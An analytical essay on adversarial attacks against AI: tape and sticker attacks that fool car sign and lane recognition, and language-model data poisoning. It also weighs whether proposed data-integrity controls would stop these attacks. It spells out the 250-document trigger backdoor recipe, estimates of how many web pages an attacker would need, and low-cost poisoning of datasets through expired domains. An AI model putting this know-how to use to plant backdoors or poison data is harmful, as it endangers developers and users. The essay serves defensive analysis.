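The 85 mph misreading in Ottenheimer's 2020 slides came from an experiment by the security company McAfee, published the week before. The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla* explains that researchers stuck a piece of tape on a 35 mph sign to distort the first digit. A Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. The researchers had looked for alterations that would still let a person easily read the sign as 35.

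The car had a camera system from Mobileye that Tesla used only from September 2014 to October 2016. Ottenheimer's heading for the slide, "2020: Tesla Misreads Speed Signs (85 MPH)", doesn't mention the tape or the age of the hardware. The test revealed a flaw in cars still on the road, but it was not evidence about the Teslas on sale in 2020.

Mobileye responded that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, which is not very convincing given how the researchers chose the alteration. Its better argument, reported by Fortune (2020), was that autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone and would also use sources such as crowdsourced maps. If the map gives a limit of 35 mph, that is good evidence that a camera reading of 85 is wrong. The map may be out of date, for example at roadworks, but the car could obey the lower limit. An attacker could then use a false sign to slow the car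 down, but not to speed it up.

### Would a real attacker bother?

Some critics accept these results but doubt they matter much. The blogger brad (2020), in *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign*, argued that nobody was likely to try the McAfee attack on real roads, and that it was unlikely to cause danger if they did. Experts who spoke to FreightWaves for *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said the lane attack fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles, but agreed that it raised safety concerns.

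Someone who wants to cause a crash has easier options, such as removing a stop sign, dropping something heavy on the road or painting a new lane line. These require no knowledge of neural networks and endanger human drivers as well. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) takes a similar view of business risk and recommends robust models only in certain cases. One of its examples is Tay, and Ottenheimer's account of that attack fits the argument well.

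Stickers do have some advantages for an attacker. If human drivers don't notice anything wrong, nobody reports it, so the stickers can stay in place and affect every car with the same weakness. The difficult research also has to be done only once, since Keen Lab needed root access to design its markings, but anyone with the design could put them on a road. A vandal would still probably choose something simpler. Someone who wants to harm a particular company's cars without being noticed is more likely to use stickers, but there may be few such people.

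A manufacturer has reason to fix some of these flaws even if no such attacker exists. Stray tape or old paint could resemble Keen Lab's stickers by chance, and a car should not drive into oncoming traffic because of them. Ottenheimer often groups accidents with attacks, which is useful here because the same repair deals with both.

### Tests on newer cars

Since the McAfee and Keen Lab experiments, researchers have found similar weaknesses in other vehicles. In early 2025, a team led by Ningfei Wang presented tests of traffic-sign recognition in commercially available cars. Wang did the work as a doctoral student at UC Irvine, which described the team's stickers as having swirling, multicoloured designs (UC Irvine, 2025). The stickers hid real signs from some vehicles and made others detect signs that were not there.

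Many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it. Wang's team found that this makes signs harder to hide, because the car needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches. But it also makes fake signs more effective, because a brief false detection can stay in the car's memory. Keen Lab had found the same with lanes, which were hard to hide and easy to fake. In both cases, a feature that helps a car cope with gaps in what its camera sees also gives more weight to false evidence.

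A more famous but less reliable test from March 2025 was reported in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025). In a video of the test, a Tesla failed to recognise a wall painted to look like the road ahead. According to an update to the article, the video used multiple takes, and Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test. The article presented the result as a weakness of Tesla's reliance on cameras. Ottenheimer made a similar complaint about the deer collision, asking why the car had "no modern sensors".

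Sensors that measure distance would help with some of these failures because they can detect a wall or the side of a trailer whatever its colour. They are much less useful against a sticker on the road or tape on a sign, which hardly changes the shape of the surface, and the car still has to judge whether the marking is genuine. The software also has to interpret the extra sensor's data correctly. According to Tesla, one of the sensors on Brown's car did detect the trailer.

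## Data poisoning and the proposal for integrity controls

Poisoning attacks target a model's training data. Ottenheimer proposed a way to protect that data in two 2025 essays he wrote with Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* appeared in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, and *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* appeared in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Schneier also posted both on his blog, Schneier on Security.

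Both men worked for Inrupt, Schneier as its chief of security architecture, and both essays recommend Solid, the basis of the data-storage technology Inrupt sells. This commercial interest is a reason to check whether the technology can solve the problems they describe, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Four kinds of integrity

The essays divide the history of the web by which security property mattered most. In the 1990s it was availability, as organisations rushed to put information online. On today's web of shops and social networks, it is confidentiality. Schneier and Ottenheimer expect it to be integrity in "Web 3.0", a decentralised web in which people own their data, mainly because of AI agents, programs that act for people by making payments or running infrastructure. An agent may act on a wrong answer that a person might have noticed.

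The IEEE Spectrum essay defines integrity as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that people can verify every transformation of it. It distinguishes four kinds of integrity.

| Kind | Requirement | Example of a failure | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Data entering a system is authentic and of good quality | One mistaken command set off Facebook's global outage in 2021 | Authenticate sources, sign sensor data, cross-check several input channels |
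| Processing | The system turns inputs into outputs correctly | A control-room process failed to refresh in the 2003 US-Canada blackout, which affected 55 million people | Formally verify algorithms, protect models cryptographically, monitor for odd behaviour |
| Storage | Information stays correct in storage and in transit | A corrupted database file forced the US aviation regulator to halt departures in 2023 | Make any change detectable, store data in several places, keep backups |
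| Contextual | Information flows only in ways that fit the setting it came from | A smart speaker listens to family conversations and uses them to build advertising profiles | Limit data to its intended purpose and enforce the limit |

None of these examples involves an outside attacker. Facebook's own engineers issued the mistaken command, so authenticating its source would not have stopped it. The smart speaker might record every word accurately, but the objection is to what its maker does with the recording. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity as a theory of privacy, so it is closer to confidentiality than to the other three.

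Schneier and Ottenheimer's ACM essay uses a wider definition of integrity, which includes accuracy, completeness and quality, and requires data to come from a trustworthy source. Integrity in this sense is much harder to guarantee. A computer can check mathematically whether a file has changed since someone signed it, but that check doesn't show whether the file was accurate when it was signed.

For AI, they propose digital signatures, continuous monitoring, certification, separation of training data from a model's outputs, and identifiers that let a component prove its identity without a central authority. They also want "cryptographic verification of training data" and better provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where data came from and who has changed it. Neither essay contains the word "poisoning", though the ACM essay warns that a system might train on polluted data.

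Schneier and Ottenheimer conclude in IEEE Spectrum that the tools for building such systems already exist. But they say research is still needed on techniques that maintain integrity despite adversarial attacks. They admit that integrity controls can slow systems down and that companies often care more about getting to market quickly. Another essay on Schneier on Security, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, calls for new systems of input, processing and output integrity, which suggests that the existing tools are not enough.

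### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported the largest poisoning experiment up to that time. They planted a backdoor in language models during training. The models behaved normally until a prompt contained a particular trigger.

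Anthropic says the team made each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then adding a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. In the poisoned documents, almost any token could follow the trigger, so training pushes the model to treat them all as about equally likely. When the trigger later appears in a prompt, the model produces gibberish.

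The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens it produces:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token. A model that assigns equal probability to 50 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. The researchers tested 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

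The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the training data was therefore:

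- Smallest model: 420,000 ÷ (20 × 600 million) = 0.0035%
- Largest model: 420,000 ÷ (20 × 13 billion) = 0.00016%

The largest model had almost 22 times as much training data as the smallest, but the attacker didn't need any more documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

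A likely reason is that the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so more clean text does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. But in a separate experiment, the team planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

The study has important limits. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could do so. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Gibberish is easy to notice and does relatively little harm, and Anthropic says that more dangerous behaviours proved harder to plant in previous work. During later training, the team did plant a more dangerous backdoor, which made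 models comply with harmful requests. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

### Getting the documents into the training data

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an outsider's comment on a web page would end up in training data. In a simulation on stored copies of pages, they found comments on 3.4% of pages, and 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived text extraction. About 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do that.

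Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The attack from the 2025 study might therefore fail against such a developer, but plausible false claims could get through. Later clean training weakened the planted opinions, more so in larger models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors in small agent models could survive later clean training and were stronger in the larger of these models, though the effect was weak with 2,500 poisoned documents.

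Ottenheimer does not appear to have commented on the 250-document study. His two integrity tests from 2023 (prompt injection and input manipulation) target a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* appears on one slide of flyingpenguin's *Pentesting AI*, but without any discussion.

### What a signature proves

Schneier and Ottenheimer do not match their controls to particular attacks, but the way signatures work makes this possible. To sign a document, a publisher calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every character, and combines it with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even a comma has changed. A successful check shows that the private key's holder signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or harmless.

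Integrity checks can stop an attacker who replaces data after its release. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a site's domain name expires, somebody else can register it and put a different picture at the old address. According to AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, a researcher registered such domains, apparently with good intentions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, at about $60. If the dataset's makers had recorded a hash of each original picture, users could detect every replacement. They would need to get the hashes from a source they trust, since an attacker can easily supply a new hash with the new picture.

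Signatures alone would not stop the 250-document attack, because the attacker can create a key and sign every document. A developer would also need a rule about whose signatures to accept. A strict rule might keep the attacker out, but it would exclude much honest writing by unknown people. A publisher who signs a whole page also signs the comments strangers have left on it, so even a strict rule could fail to block the comments that Graf and colleagues studied unless each comment needed its own signature.

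A reader of the ACM essay on Schneier's blog raised a similar objection. He asked why it matters that nobody altered information if it comes from an unauthenticated source. He suggested that developers would also need something like reputation to weed out bad sources.

One of the essays' own examples, the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, reveals another weakness. Russian hackers inserted malicious code while the company was packaging an update. SolarWinds then signed the infected update with its own key, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. A developer could likewise unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and sign it, and the signature would show customers only that the model had not been altered since it was signed.

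Solid would not help much here either. A pod can protect an honest person's records from tampering and unwanted use, but an attacker can publish poisoned documents from a pod too. Deleting a document from a pod doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Tracing an attack afterwards

Provenance is more useful once somebody has found a poisoned document, because the developer can then look for others from the same source and identify the models trained on them. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model, which is easier with good records.

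But someone has to discover the attack before anyone can trace it, and a model with a backdoor behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger. The attacker could also spread 250 documents across 250 accounts, so finding one would reveal little about the rest. Even if the developer finds them all, removing their effect may require expensive retraining.

### Genuine data that misleads

Other attacks don't involve tampering with data. If a car's camera signs its images, a picture of misleading stickers on the road will pass every check because the picture is genuine. Prompt injection, which the IEEE Spectrum essay lists as an input integrity failure, can also pass such checks, since an email with a valid signature from a known sender may still contain hidden instructions for an AI assistant.

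A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) describes a harmless example. A journalist published an invented ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and within about 24 hours major chatbots were repeating it as fact. They probably found the post through a web search, since a day is very little time to retrain a model, so this probably wasn't poisoning in the strict sense. The chatbots cited the post, so knowing the source didn't prevent the error.

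Schneier and Ottenheimer's proposal to cross-check several input channels is more promising for these cases. Their list of failures includes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control system pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data. A signature would have confirmed only that the reading came from the right sensor. The plane had a second sensor of the same kind, but the system did not compare the two. Cross-checking is less reliable for text on the web, because one attacker can write several documents that appear independent.

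Defending against trained backdoors also requires work on the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) divides existing defences into those that detect a backdoor and those that remove it. Developers can also filter training data, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that some poisoning survives such defences. They can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, such as payments. Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent's actions and tracking where its training data came from.

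The essays' calls for monitoring and for separating parts of a system fit this approach but are vague. Schneier and Ottenheimer name five existing protocols, mostly for identity and data storage, but no method for finding a backdoor.
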